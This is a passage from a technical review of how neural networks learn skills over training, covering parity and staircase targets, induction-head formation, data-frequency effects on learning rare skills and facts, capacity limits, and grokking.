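For two-layer networks, this means training takes at least order d^(k−1) steps, up to logarithmic factors, when k ≥ 2, and at least order d steps when k = 1. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, a learning rate of at most about 1/√d, and a loss equal to minus the product of the output and the label. A similar result covers deep networks, but it requires the first layer to be much narrower than d and assumes, without proof, that the gradients stay well behaved.

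A low information exponent doesn't guarantee fast learning. Barzilai and Shamir also considered the target sin(u · x), where u has length √d. Its information exponent is 1, but the slope is exponentially small in d. Even a network made of sine neurons can't learn it within exp(d^(1/3)) steps once d is large enough. That expression is only about 22,000 at d = 1,000, which would be a manageable number of steps, but it is about 10^43 at d = 1,000,000.

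All these counts assume that no example appears twice. Reusing examples can avoid some of the bounds, for reasons that fall under the topic of small samples and repeated data.

### Staircases and leaps

The information exponent describes the slope at the start of training. If a skill has several parts, the slope may be quite different once the network has learned the first one, because each part can make the next easier to find.

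Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared the parity x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which they call a staircase. Both targets depend on three hidden bits out of d, each +1 or −1. Methods that learn only a weighted sum of fixed features need on the order of d³ examples or more to learn either target. A neural network can learn the staircase, but not the parity, from on the order of d examples.

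A small model shows why. In it, a neuron has weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on the relevant bits, and its correlation with each product of bits is the product of the corresponding weights. For the parity, each weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, as in the block model. If all three weights start at 0.01, they take 99 units of time to reach 1.

For the staircase, training increases w₁ + w₁w₂ + w₁w₂w₃. The slope for w₁ is 1 + w₂ + w₂w₃, which starts at about 1, so w₁ grows immediately. The slope for w₂ is w₁ + w₁w₃, which starts at about 0.01 but rises with w₁. The slope for w₃ is w₁w₂, which becomes large once the other two weights have grown. All three weights reach 1 in less than 2 units of time. If the weights start at 0.001 instead, the parity takes 999 units and the staircase still takes less than 2.

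The network learns the target far sooner when the two shorter terms are added, even though they make it more complicated to write down. With those terms, strengthening w₁ reduces the loss even before w₂ and w₃ are useful.

The leap measures this. When the target is written as a sum of products of bits, its leap is the largest number of new bits that any product introduces, with the products ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase has a leap of 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 2, and the three-bit parity has a leap of 3. A target can have a leap of 1 even if its hints don't form a chain. In x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, for example, the first four terms reveal all the relevant bits one at a time.

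Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that a target with leap L takes on the order of d^(L−1) steps of online training, or on the order of d if L is 1. A parity of six bits alone would need about d⁵ steps. Adding the parity of the first three bits to the target would reduce this to about d², because the network could then take two leaps of three bits each. For d = 1,000, the number of steps would fall from about 10^15 to about a million.

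They tested the idea on a target made of four products, containing 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the 100 input bits. A network with 300 neurons learned them one after another, with a plateau before each sudden drop in error. The leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5, and the waits were roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. Because a network can go through several long plateaus in one run, a flat loss curve late in training doesn't mean the network has learned all it can.

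### What the proofs cover

The 2022 result is a theorem about two-layer networks in the mean-field regime, where many neurons each contribute a little to the output. Such a network can learn a fixed target from order d examples only if the leap is 1. A leap of 1 is nearly sufficient, but training fails for some special choices of the coefficients in front of the products.

The 2023 conjecture is meant to apply to ordinary fully connected networks, but its proof covers only two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and targets whose products are nested inside one another. The proof also assumes that the first layer is trained before the second and that the size of the weights is limited during training. The experiment with 14 bits trained both layers together without these restrictions, which is some reason to think that only the proof requires them.

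Learners that can only query correlations need at least on the order of d^L queries when the inputs are made of bits. This lower bound matches d^(L−1) steps at about d operations per neuron. For normally distributed inputs, Abbe and colleagues could prove a lower bound of only d^(L/2).

The theory also assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed while d grows. With many relevant bits, a leap of 1 may not be enough. For example, the network can quickly learn from single-bit terms which 50 bits matter, but it still has to compute their parity. None of the proofs that training succeeds covers transformers, so applying the leap to language models relies on an analogy.

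### Two attention heads that need each other

An induction head is a good test of the analogy because it depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, with each name a single token. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, marks each position with the token before it, so the position of "Lovelace" is marked with "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to the position with that mark and predicts the token there, "Lovelace".

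It isn't obvious how training could build this pair, since the induction head needs the marks to work, and the marks are no use for this task without an induction head. If each part were worthless until the other was complete, there would be no gradient toward building either one, and both would have to appear together by luck.

Neel Nanda and colleagues suggested that half-formed parts are already slightly useful. Randomly initialised heads put a little attention on every position, including the right one. A faint mark combined with a faint tendency to attend to it improves the prediction very slightly, which is enough for gradient descent to follow.

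The same kind of small model shows how much this helps. If a and b, between 0 and 1, measure how well developed the two heads are, and the benefit is a × b, then the slope for a is b and the slope for b is a. If both start at exactly zero, neither ever changes. If both start at 0.01, they grow exponentially and reach 1 after 4.6 units of time, compared with 99 for three parts that all need one another. As with an information exponent of 2, there is a plateau, but its length grows only logarithmically as the starting values shrink.

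The previous-token head may also be useful by itself, since the last two tokens together often predict the next one better than the last token alone. If this adds a constant 0.1 to the slope for a, the wait falls from 4.6 units to 2.9, and the pair would form in about 3.1 units even if both heads started at exactly zero. Training then learns the previous-token head first, which leaves a leap of only one new part.

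This explains how such a circuit could form without a lucky accident and why it would seem to appear suddenly, but it doesn't show that all circuits form this way. The benefit may be closer to a product of five parts than of two, in which case the early slopes would be very shallow.

### A rate equation for circuits

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, takes a harsher view of how circuits form. This is an unreviewed preprint from July 2026 by one independent researcher. It proposes that parts which are useful by themselves form early and easily, but that the remaining parts have to fall into place together in one random attempt. The comparison is with a crystal, which can't grow until enough molecules happen to line up. The proposed rate of formation is

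rate = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D.

N is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, and ν is how often an attempt to form it occurs. σ(c) is the training signal from the data, which depends on c, the share of the data that exercises the skill. K is the number of parts, and β is the penalty for each part. D is the rate at which training breaks up unfinished circuits.

The exponential comes from multiplying probabilities. If each of K parts is independently in place with probability p during an attempt, all K are in place with probability p^K, which equals e^(−βK) with β = −ln p. With p = 0.1, three parts are all in place once in 1,000 attempts on average, and five parts once in 100,000.

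The equation implies that parts already in place no longer add to the wait. To test this, Dong trained small two-layer transformers to compute the parity of K bits in a short window of text. Dong first taught some networks part of the task, one bit at a time, then measured how long they took to learn the full task. Networks with three bits left to learn took a median of 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 (1.37 times as long) for a four-part circuit, and 5,412 (1.19 times as long) for a five-part circuit. When the networks started from nothing, larger circuits took up to about 13 times as long as smaller ones.

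This fits the idea of a leap, in which only new variables count as well, but the measurements are rough. The 95% intervals for the three medians all contain the whole range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so the test could easily have missed a twofold difference. With a window of five positions, an additional part made the wait 2.1 times as long. With six positions, it made the wait 3.9 times as long, and with seven or more the runs exceeded their time limit. The wait therefore depends on the number of candidates for each missing part as well as the number of missing parts.

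In an earlier version of the experiment, the task was to add up the previous K tokens, and Dong expected each increase in K to lengthen the wait. The median waits for K from 2 to 6 were 300, 1,738, 1,175, 938 and 962 steps. From K = 3 onwards, the networks had found a shortcut. Consecutive sums differ only by the token that enters and the token that drops out, so the answer can be worked out from two earlier tokens whatever K is. Dong withdrew these results as measurements of how much each part adds to the wait. Any estimate of this sort can have the same problem, because training may find a solution with a different number of parts from the one the experimenter has in mind.

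### Do real circuits need a lucky coincidence?

Dong also removed attention heads from Pythia models at different points in training. In 32 cases where a capability depended on at least two heads, removing one of them left a median of 17% of the capability. If each head contributed its own share, between 50% and 83% would have remained. Removing some other head at random made no difference.

That is weaker evidence for a lucky coincidence than it seems. Dong counts a head as a part only if the capability depends heavily on it, which partly guarantees a large drop. A finished circuit can also depend on all its parts even if training built it gradually. In the model with benefit a × b, setting a to zero removes the whole benefit, yet both heads had a nonzero gradient from the start.

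Estimates of how much each added part lengthens the wait suggest that real models build these skills gradually. In the parity experiments, one more part multiplied the wait by at least 11. In Pythia, β is about 0.23, so one more part multiplies it by only 1.26. Dong accepts that formation in real models is "not a blind combinatorial search at all" and attributes the smaller increase to the parts that form early by themselves.

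The Pythia estimate comes mainly from comparing when the two heads arrive. Across five models, the induction head arrived at about 1.24 times the training step of the previous-token head. Dong kept this ratio fixed and used it to predict when the induction head would arrive in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. The ratio was also 1.24 in OLMo-1B, a model from a different family.

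This could be a practical way to forecast a capability before any test detects it. But five of the six new models were versions of Pythia trained on the same collection with near-duplicates removed, so they were not a very demanding test of the method. A constant ratio also doesn't show that the rate equation is right, since gradual building could produce one too. Dong presents the result as a counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues, who emphasise how random starting weights affect the timing. The two findings are compatible, because chance could determine when the earlier head appears, and that time would then give a good estimate of when the later one will appear.

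### A minimum share of the data, and a deadline

The −D term lets the rate fall to zero. If the relevant data is too scarce, training breaks up unfinished circuits faster than it builds them, and a longer run doesn't help. Dong tested this by training the smallest models further on plain text mixed with passages of repeated tokens, which reward induction. In models with 70 million parameters, the skill appeared in none of 12 runs when those passages made up 26% or less of the mix, and in 4 of 5 runs at 28%. At 20%, even batches eight times larger made no difference. The minimum share was lower for larger models, at about 17% for 410 million parameters.

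Experiments with small networks suggest that a task needs a minimum share of the training data when it competes with other skills the network is still learning. Diluting the task with random tokens did not lengthen the wait, because random tokens contain nothing to learn. Filler with a single easy copying skill produced no minimum share either, since the network soon mastered that skill. A minimum appeared only when the filler contained 24 copying skills, more than the network could finish learning. Ordinary text also contains practically endless material to learn, which would explain why the Pythia runs had a minimum share.

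The 26% figure is specific to this set-up. The public Pythia models developed induction heads on ordinary text, and Dong's runs processed far fewer tokens than normal pretraining. A few of the Pythia runs that failed below the threshold might also have succeeded with much more time, since in the small networks some runs near the minimum took about 5,000 steps and others around 100,000.

Dong also found that training the smallest Pythia model on plain text first made the skill take longer to appear after the switch to the richer mix. The wait rose from 506 steps with no plain text to 1,108 after 600 steps of it. After 3,600 steps of plain text, the skill did not appear in 4,400 further steps. Loss on held-out text, the usual measure of progress, kept falling and so did not reveal the problem. More training on other data lowered the odds of learning the skill, whereas past failures in blind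 search leave the odds unchanged.

The proposed cause is that heads become specialized for other tasks and N runs out. Resetting the weights that determine where the heads attend restored the skill in 6 of 6 runs, while resetting the weights that determine what they pass on restored it in none. Raising the share of repeated passages to 72% also restored the skill. In the small networks, a short period of other training helped, apparently because it produced heads that the new task could use. The larger Pythia models kept their ability to learn for longer, but many of these comparisons rest on only two or three runs.

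### The assumption about mixing

The rate equation treats training as a series of fresh attempts. This is justified only if the network explores the states available before the skill appears, and loses dependence on its starting point, faster than the circuit forms. Dong says nobody has proved this mixing assumption for transformers trained with SGD. The theorems on parity and leaps separately support the exponential difficulty of finding several parts at once, but the picture of repeated random attempts depends on mixing.

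If the assumption holds, waiting times should follow the same memoryless pattern as blind search. Dong ran 60 seeds at each of several difficulty levels. On the easiest tasks, nearly all runs took the same time. On the hardest, the waits spread out in roughly the predicted way after a minimum delay, but these were the addition tasks on which the networks had found the shortcut.

Training times can also vary across seeds without repeated attempts, if some starting weights are closer to a solution. In Barak and colleagues' parity experiments, runs with identical starting weights but different data finished at similar times, so the starting weights still influenced when they finished. Running the same test on Dong's hardest tasks would show whether the variation comes from the starting weights or from chance during training.

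## How often the training data rewards the skill

Ordinary text seldom requires any one skill, unlike the examples in the parity and single-index tasks. Most text contains no chess notation or long division, so a network trained on the average loss over all of it gets only a weak signal about either.

### A diluted gradient

Suppose a skill matters in a fraction f of training examples, and some of the network's weights affect the loss only on those examples. The average loss is f times the average loss on those examples plus (1 − f) times the average loss on the rest. The second term doesn't depend on these weights, so the gradient with respect to them is f times what it would be if the skill mattered in every example.

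With the earlier loss (w − 3)² and a learning rate of 0.1, w came within 0.04 of the best value in 20 steps. If that loss applied to only one example in 1,000, each step would close a five-thousandth of the remaining distance instead of a fifth, and coming within 0.04 would take about 21,600 steps. With plain gradient descent and no other obstacle, the number of steps grows roughly as 1/f, where f is the fraction of examples the loss applies to.

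A higher learning rate helps only until common skills overshoot. If another weight has the same kind of loss on half of all examples, any learning rate above 2 makes that weight overshoot by more at every step. Even at a learning rate of 2, the rare skill takes more than a thousand steps.

The f in this calculation is how often the skill is useful, which can differ from how often particular words appear. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how trained Pythia models copy a token from earlier in the text, and found no reliable evidence that the models use different computations for rare and common tokens. Practice on common tokens therefore probably helps a model copy rare ones.

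### Momentum, Adam and shared weights

Momentum adds a fading share of earlier updates to each new one. At the usual setting of 0.9, a constant gradient eventually moves a weight ten times as far per step as it would without momentum. The speedup is the same for all slowly learned skills, so a skill half as common in the training data still takes twice as long to learn.

Adam can change how the wait for a skill depends on its frequency, because it divides each weight's average slope by the typical size of that weight's recent slopes. If a skill is a thousand times rarer, both numbers are a thousand times smaller, so the frequency f cancels. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues illustrate this in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) with sign descent, a simpler relative of Adam that moves every weight a fixed distance downhill. At 0.01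 per step, the weight w takes 300 steps from 0 to 3, however rare the skill is.

Adam fully cancels the effect of a skill's rarity only if the skill appears in practically every batch. Suppose it appears in one batch in 100 and the slope is zero in the others. The average slope is then a hundredth of the slope in that one batch, but the root mean square, which Adam divides by, is a tenth of it. Adam therefore moves the weight at a tenth of full speed. If the skill appears in a fraction f of batches, the wait is proportional to 1/√f, as long as Adam's running averages cover many batches that contain the skill.

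The weights also have to serve that skill alone. If other text uses the same weight, it largely determines the typical size of the weight's slope. Adam then divides by a number that hardly depends on f, and the wait grows as 1/f again. Lu and Zhang (2026) model fact learning this way in *What the Loss Curve Misses*. Each exposure to a fact adds a fixed amount of progress, and the network recalls the fact once the total passes a threshold.

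### Rare tokens and rare classes

Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small and grouped the tokens it had to predict by frequency, with about 10% of the data in each group. SGD made little or no progress on the rare tokens, while Adam made progress on every group.

They then reproduced the effect with pictures of handwritten digits. Half the pictures came from the ten original classes, with about 5,000 pictures each. The other half came from about 10,000 new classes with five pictures each, which they made by copying pictures and adding a barcode in a corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam again made progress on both halves. On the ten original classes alone, both methods brought the loss to zero.

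The gap remained when every update used the whole dataset, so it can't be due to rare classes missing from small batches. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD, as expected from the dilution argument. But these experiments measured loss on the training data, so they show how fast a network fits rare classes, not when it can correctly classify new examples of them.

Gradient descent normally learns common skills faster than rare ones because the examples of a common skill change the same weights in the same direction. If the inputs are all nearly orthogonal, meaning that no example resembles any other, it fits rare classes as fast as common ones. The network then has to learn each example separately, so a common class gains nothing from having more examples.

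### Many sudden gains in one smooth curve

A language model has many skills to learn, and it needs some far more often than others. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, or quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. If we rank the quanta from most to least used, the kth matters in a fraction of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive number that sets how quickly use falls off.

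If the wait is inversely proportional to frequency and the first skill takes T steps, the nth takes

T × n^(α+1).

With α = 0.5, the tenth skill takes about 32T, the hundredth takes 1,000T and the ten-thousandth takes a million T.

After S steps, the network has therefore learned about n = (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) skills. The loss it could still remove is proportional to the combined frequency of the missing skills. This is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k above n, which is close to n^(−α)/α. Substituting for n gives

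remaining loss ∝ (S/T)^(−α/(α+1)).

With α = 0.5 the exponent is 1/3, so a thousand times more training leaves a tenth of the loss.

The loss curve looks smooth because learning any one skill reduces the loss only slightly. The nth skill removes about α/n of the remaining loss, so with α = 0.5 the hundredth removes about 0.5%.

The derivation assumes that all the skills are equally hard, that each lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, and that none depends on another. The last assumption does not hold for staircases, where learning one skill makes the next easier to find.

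### Five hundred parities at once

To test the model, Michaud and colleagues combined 500 sparse parity problems into one task. Each input had 600 bits. A single 1 among the first 500 indicated which problem to solve, and the answer was the parity of three particular bits among the other 100. The problems were equally hard, but their frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. The most common problem made up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about 0.006%, or about one example in each batch of 20,000.

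A network with one hidden layer, trained with Adam, learned the problems roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss across all problems fell smoothly.

The wait grew as f^(−0.81), where f is the problem's frequency, which is somewhat slower than 1/f. The most common problem is 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest, so by this fit the rarest takes about 1,150 times as long to learn. Adam partly cancels f, which would have this sort of effect, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

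The average loss fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. The shorter waits alone would give an exponent of only about 0.35. Part of the difference is probably because the list stops at 500, so the skills left to learn eventually run out, which wouldn't happen with an endless list.

The evidence from language models is much weaker. The way Pythia's loss falls with model size implies an α of about 0.083, which would make the exponent for training steps about 0.077. Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06. They also looked for skills directly by sorting 10,000 tokens into groups with similar gradients, and found that group sizes fell off with an exponent of 1.24, where the theory predicts 1.08. But on the parity task, the same method gave about 1.1 when the true value was 1.4. An error that large makes the near-agreement for language weak evidence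 for the theory.

### Why rare skills wait their turn

The quantization model assumes that a rare skill appears after a delay instead of growing gradually from the start of training. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute this delay to the network's layers. In a one-layer model, a single weight sets the strength of a skill, which follows the curve 1 − e^(−ft) and so rises immediately. In a two-layer model, the strength is the product of two weights, and each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, as with the two attention heads.

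If both weights start at 0.01, the strength of the skill reaches one half at time 4.6/f. A skill with f = 0.1 is half learned at time 46. By then, a skill with f = 0.01 has reached only 0.025% of its full strength. In the one-layer model, it would be at 37%. Because rarity lengthens the plateau as well as the rise, the model learns skills one after another.

Nam and colleagues report that this kind of model, calibrated on the first skill, closely tracked a real two-layer network on the combined parity task. The model starts with the parity functions and training only strengthens them, so the difficulty of finding the right bits is captured only through the calibration.

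### Rarity multiplies difficulty

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, include that hard part. Their target extends the single-index model to many hidden directions:

target = a₁σ(v₁ · x) + a₂σ(v₂ · x) + … + a_P σ(v_P · x).

As before, x is a list of d standard normal numbers, and v₁ to v_P are hidden directions at right angles to one another. The function σ is the same for all of them. It is even, meaning that σ(−z) = σ(z), and its information exponent, which measures how flat the loss is at the start, is 2I with I at least 2. The strength of the pth direction is a_p = p^(−β)/Z. The number β, which is above 1/2, sets how quickly the strengths fall, and the constant Z makes their squares add up to 1. With a learning rate of η, online SGD learns the pth direction after about

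p^β × d^(I−1) / η

steps, leaving out logarithmic factors.

The case I = 2 shows where the two factors come from. Let u be the squared overlap between a neuron and its hidden direction. While u is small, it grows at a rate of about 8a_p u² per unit of time, where a unit is 1/η steps. The solution is

u = 1/(1/u₀ − 8a_p t).

The starting value u₀ is about 1/d, so u stays tiny until t is close to d/(8a_p), then rises sharply. For d = 1,000, the rise comes at t ≈ 125 for a direction of strength a_p = 1 and at t ≈ 12,500 for one of strength 0.01. A weaker signal slows growth throughout the plateau, so it multiplies the wait that flatness already causes.

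With β = 1, the hundredth direction takes about 100 times as long as the first in the same run. This factor of 100 multiplies the factor d^(I−1), which for d = 1,000 is a thousand if I = 2 and a million if I = 3.

The number of examples needed is higher still, because noise would swamp a weak direction unless the learning rate were smaller. If η is just small enough for the pth direction, the number of examples grows as p^(2β) × d^(2I−1), apart from a factor that depends on P. A run designed to reach the hundredth direction would need about 10,000 times as many examples as one designed for only the first.

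Michaud and colleagues assumed that skills don't interfere with one another, and Ren and colleagues prove this for their setting. While the neurons are small, they hardly affect each other, and once a neuron has learned a direction, that direction no longer contributes to the loss. The proof requires slightly more neurons than directions to be learned, and it requires P to be no larger than a small power of d.

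Every example contains every direction, so the strengths a_p are not frequencies. A weak direction gives a faint signal in every example, unlike a rare skill, which gives a strong signal in only a few. The average slope can be the same in both cases, but the noise may differ, so the formula applies to rare skills only by analogy.

### Counting exposures to a fact

Invented facts are useful for testing this because the experimenter can control exactly how often they appear. Lu and Zhang wrote biographies of 20,000 imaginary people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. They divided the people into nine equal groups and varied how often each person's biography appeared, from once in the first group to 256 times in the last, doubling from group to group. The training data was about a billion tokens of mostly web text.

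A network with 42.5 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer during training. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. Because the rise is so gradual, the number of exposures needed to learn a fact depends heavily on the chosen recall threshold. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) avoids this problem by reporting recall as a function of the number of exposures.

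Lu and Zhang mainly studied rounding errors. When they trained the same network with 4-bit arithmetic, it needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although its final loss was only about 2% higher. In their model, rounding errors increase the number that Adam divides by. If the errors doubled the mean squared gradient of every weight, each exposure would have 1/√2 times the effect, so the network would need 1.41 times as many. Raising the learning rate did not make up the difference, because the errors also obscure part of the signal.

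The delay barely changed the loss because the loss depends mostly on common facts. In the biographies, the group that appears most often contains a ninth of the people but accounts for half of the text. Someone who compared only the two loss curves would conclude that 4-bit training did almost no harm.

In natural text, frequency predicts much less about whether a model will learn any single fact. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a billion-parameter model and found that it recalled common facts better overall. But it learned about 8% of the facts mentioned ten times or fewer, and forgot about 5% of those mentioned more than 1,000 times. A single correct answer counted as learning a fact, so lucky guesses may account for some of the rare facts it learned.

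### When more exposures do not help

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a longer training run can always make up for a fact appearing less often, as it could if learning the fact took a fixed number of exposures. They trained Pythia-style models with 70 million parameters on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies, varying the biographies' share of the mixture from 20% to 80%.

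When the share was above about 40%, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy was proportional to 1/share, as the simple theory predicts. Below that, it grew much faster as the share fell. At 25%, it was more than 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted, and more than twice what an exponential predicted. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, by which time each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

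Three thousand exposures were not enough in Gu and colleagues' experiment, while 10 to 100 were enough in Lu and Zhang's. The results look less contradictory if we compare shares of the training text. In Gu and colleagues' 20% mixture, each biography took up about 0.6 tokens per million. In Lu and Zhang's mixture, a person who appeared ten times had about the same share, and recall was only starting to rise at that level. A person who appeared 64 times had a share more than six times as large. The comparison is rough because the networks and scoring rules differ, but it suggests that frequency matters separately from the total count.

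Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity. Suppose that using one more bit of a model's capacity on web text would cut its average loss by a ten-millionth of a bit. Using that bit on a fact would cut the loss by the fact's frequency, so a fact that comes up less than once in ten million predictions isn't worth storing, even if the model has room for it. Equally frequent facts all become worth storing at once, which explains why accuracy jumps suddenly as their share rises.

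A larger model has already learned the more valuable regularities of web text, so it can learn rarer facts. The measured minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28.

A model can learn more facts from fewer distinct examples if each is repeated more often. Gu and colleagues found that models with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, even when these made up 30% of the training data. At that share, performance on other tasks had fallen by more than the researchers considered acceptable. When they kept only a quarter of the biographies and repeated them more often, accuracy rose to 23.5%. Accuracy was 39.8% when they kept 56.25% of the biographies, but nearly zero when they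 kept 62.5%.

Shortening the text that states each fact has a similar effect. Gu and colleagues condensed real Wikipedia biographies into brief entries with a name, a birth date and an occupation, and added them without raising the overall share of biographical text. Each fact then appeared roughly three times as often, and the model learned about 20 times as many facts. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, tripling the frequency would only have cut the time needed to learn each fact to a third.

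The same sharp transition appeared when the rare material was about calculating the slope of a line between two points, with new coordinates each time, so the threshold isn't limited to memorised facts.

### How common skills erase rare ones

Limited storage explains which features a network has at the end of a very long run, but not how training gets there. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies limited storage using a mixture of simple regression tasks and a network with room for only N features. The best network keeps the N features with the highest utility, defined as the frequency of a task times how much the feature reduces that task's loss. If the lowest utility among the stored features is 0.001, a feature that would cut its task's loss by 0.5 is kept only if that task makes up more than one in 500 examples. Otherwise, training may pick up the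 feature briefly, but the common tasks soon overwrite it.

In one experiment, researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Small networks learned a little from each batch but lost it before the next. Larger networks kept enough for the gains to add up.

Huang and colleagues trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, adding examples of two artificial tasks at frequencies from about 1,000 per batch down to one every ten batches. One task was to compare tokens by a hidden ordering, and the other was a form of addition. Models learned the more frequent tasks first, and only the larger models learned the rare versions well enough to handle new examples.

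The gradients suggest why. In a model with 20 million parameters, the gradient from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction relevant to the comparison task, with a typical cosine of about 0.10. In a model with a billion parameters, the overlap was practically zero, so training on ordinary text had practically no effect on the weights used for the task.

If models forget between encounters, the order of the data should matter too. Huang and colleagues kept the overall frequency of the comparison task fixed but bunched its examples, adding N of them every N batches. Short gaps between bunches made almost no difference, but the longest, up to 100 batches, left the model with a higher loss on the task. A few examples of a rare skill would therefore be better spread evenly through training than put in one block.

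### A floor or a very long wait

A finite training run cannot show that a model would never learn a skill. Gu and colleagues' results at low shares fit two explanations equally well: the wait rises steeply, or there is a true floor, a share below which the model never learns the skill. A model that fails after 512 billion tokens might conceivably succeed after 50 trillion. In Huang and colleagues' regression tasks, however, the floor follows from the mathematics, because the best possible small network leaves out the rare feature. Training ten times as long did not lower the loss on these tasks.

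Which rule applies seems to depend on whether skills compete for the network's capacity. The 500 parities did not have to compete in a wide enough network, and their waits stayed close to 1/f across a 6,000-fold range of frequencies. Floors and near-floors appear when the rest of the data still contains more useful things to learn than the network has room for, which also fits the minimum share that Dong found for induction heads. Extrapolating 1/f from frequent skills to rare ones is therefore probably too optimistic for a small model trained on ordinary text. The 1/f rule should hold down to lower frequencies in a larger model, but the largest models in these experiments had only about 7 billion parameters.

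## Small samples and repeated examples

In online training, every example is new, but when data is scarce, a network has to train on the same examples many times. How long a skill takes to appear then depends on both how many distinct examples are needed to identify it and how many steps training takes to learn it from them. Extra steps can't supply information missing from the examples, and training can fail even when the examples contain enough information.

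In sparse parity, it takes far fewer examples to identify the relevant bits than to train a network to find them. With three relevant bits out of fifty, as in the earlier example, 20 examples almost always rule out every triple except the right one. But a network trained on only those 20 examples will almost certainly not find it. A network with thousands of weights can fit 20 labels in many ways, and once it has, the loss and its slope are both close to zero.

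Repeating examples also doesn't average out noise. The errors in fresh examples cancel, so enough of them will reveal even a faint slope. But a fixed dataset produces the same error on every pass, at least while the weights are near their starting values.

### Trading data for width, steps and luck

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, worked out how far other resources can make up for a small dataset. They started from the statistical-query bound for parity. Suppose a network has r parameters and trains for T steps on m examples. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its chance of learning the hardest parity of k bits out of n is at most about

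2 × r × T × m / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets of k bits. For n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 sets. A network with 10,000 parameters that trains for 1,000 steps on 10,000 examples has at most about a 1% chance. Ten times as many parameters, steps or examples would raise that limit to about 12%, though a higher limit doesn't guarantee success. Like other statistical-query bounds, this one assumes worst-case errors.

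To show that such trades are possible, Edelman and colleagues analysed a two-layer network with an unusual start. Each hidden neuron begins with s randomly chosen input weights at 1 and the rest at 0. If k is even and s is odd and large enough, gradient descent learns the parity with probability at least 99%, given

- a width of order (n/s)^k neurons, and
- a dataset of order (s/k)^(k−1) × n² log n examples.

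The number of steps depends on the permitted error but not on n. The proof relies on lucky neurons, whose s active weights happen to include all k relevant bits. Training a lucky neuron takes fewer examples because the relevant bits must be found among s candidates instead of n. Reducing s to a tenth makes lucky neurons 10^k times rarer and cuts the data requirement by a factor of 10^(k−1). For k = 4, the network must be 10,000 times wider but needs only a thousandth of the data.

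Width therefore acts as a parallel search. If one neuron in 10,000 has a good enough start, a network with 1,000 neurons has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a network with 30,000 neurons has about a 95% chance. The formula is the same as for blind search, but here gradient descent also strengthens the successful tries. Width helps in this way only if training changes the first-layer weights substantially, because a network with fixed features needs on the order of n^k examples however wide it is.

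Some neurons can also start with s of the k relevant bits, where s is smaller than k, so training only has to find the other k − s. With n = 600 and k = 6, and leaving out constants, s = 2 requires 10,000 neurons and a million examples, while s = 4 requires 100 million neurons and only 100 examples. The theorem shows that after a single gradient step the network contains a part that roughly computes the parity, but not that further training would isolate that part.

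Edelman and colleagues also ran about 200,000 experiments, with widths from 10 to 100,000 and datasets from 100 to a million examples. Many used ordinary starting weights. For n = 100 and k = 3, wide networks learned the parity perfectly from datasets far smaller than n^k, or one million. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed less data and took fewer steps, although each step required more computation. When the dataset was barely large enough, successful runs took many more steps. In some narrower networks, adding data lowered the success rate.

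These problems are too small to test the bound. A network with 300 hidden neurons has 30,000 first-layer weights, and there are only 161,700 possible triples, so the bound already allows success after one step on three examples. The experiments still support the idea of parallel search. Starting each neuron with just two active weights worked best. Greater width also helped on small samples from 16 real tabular datasets, though Edelman and colleagues call those comparisons preliminary.

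### Grokking

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training examples. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported it in small transformers trained on arithmetic and similar tasks. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside such a network during the delay.

The task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A one-layer transformer was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and every step used all of the training pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

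The finished network turns each number into angles around a circle and adds the angles. For a possible answer c, its score is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

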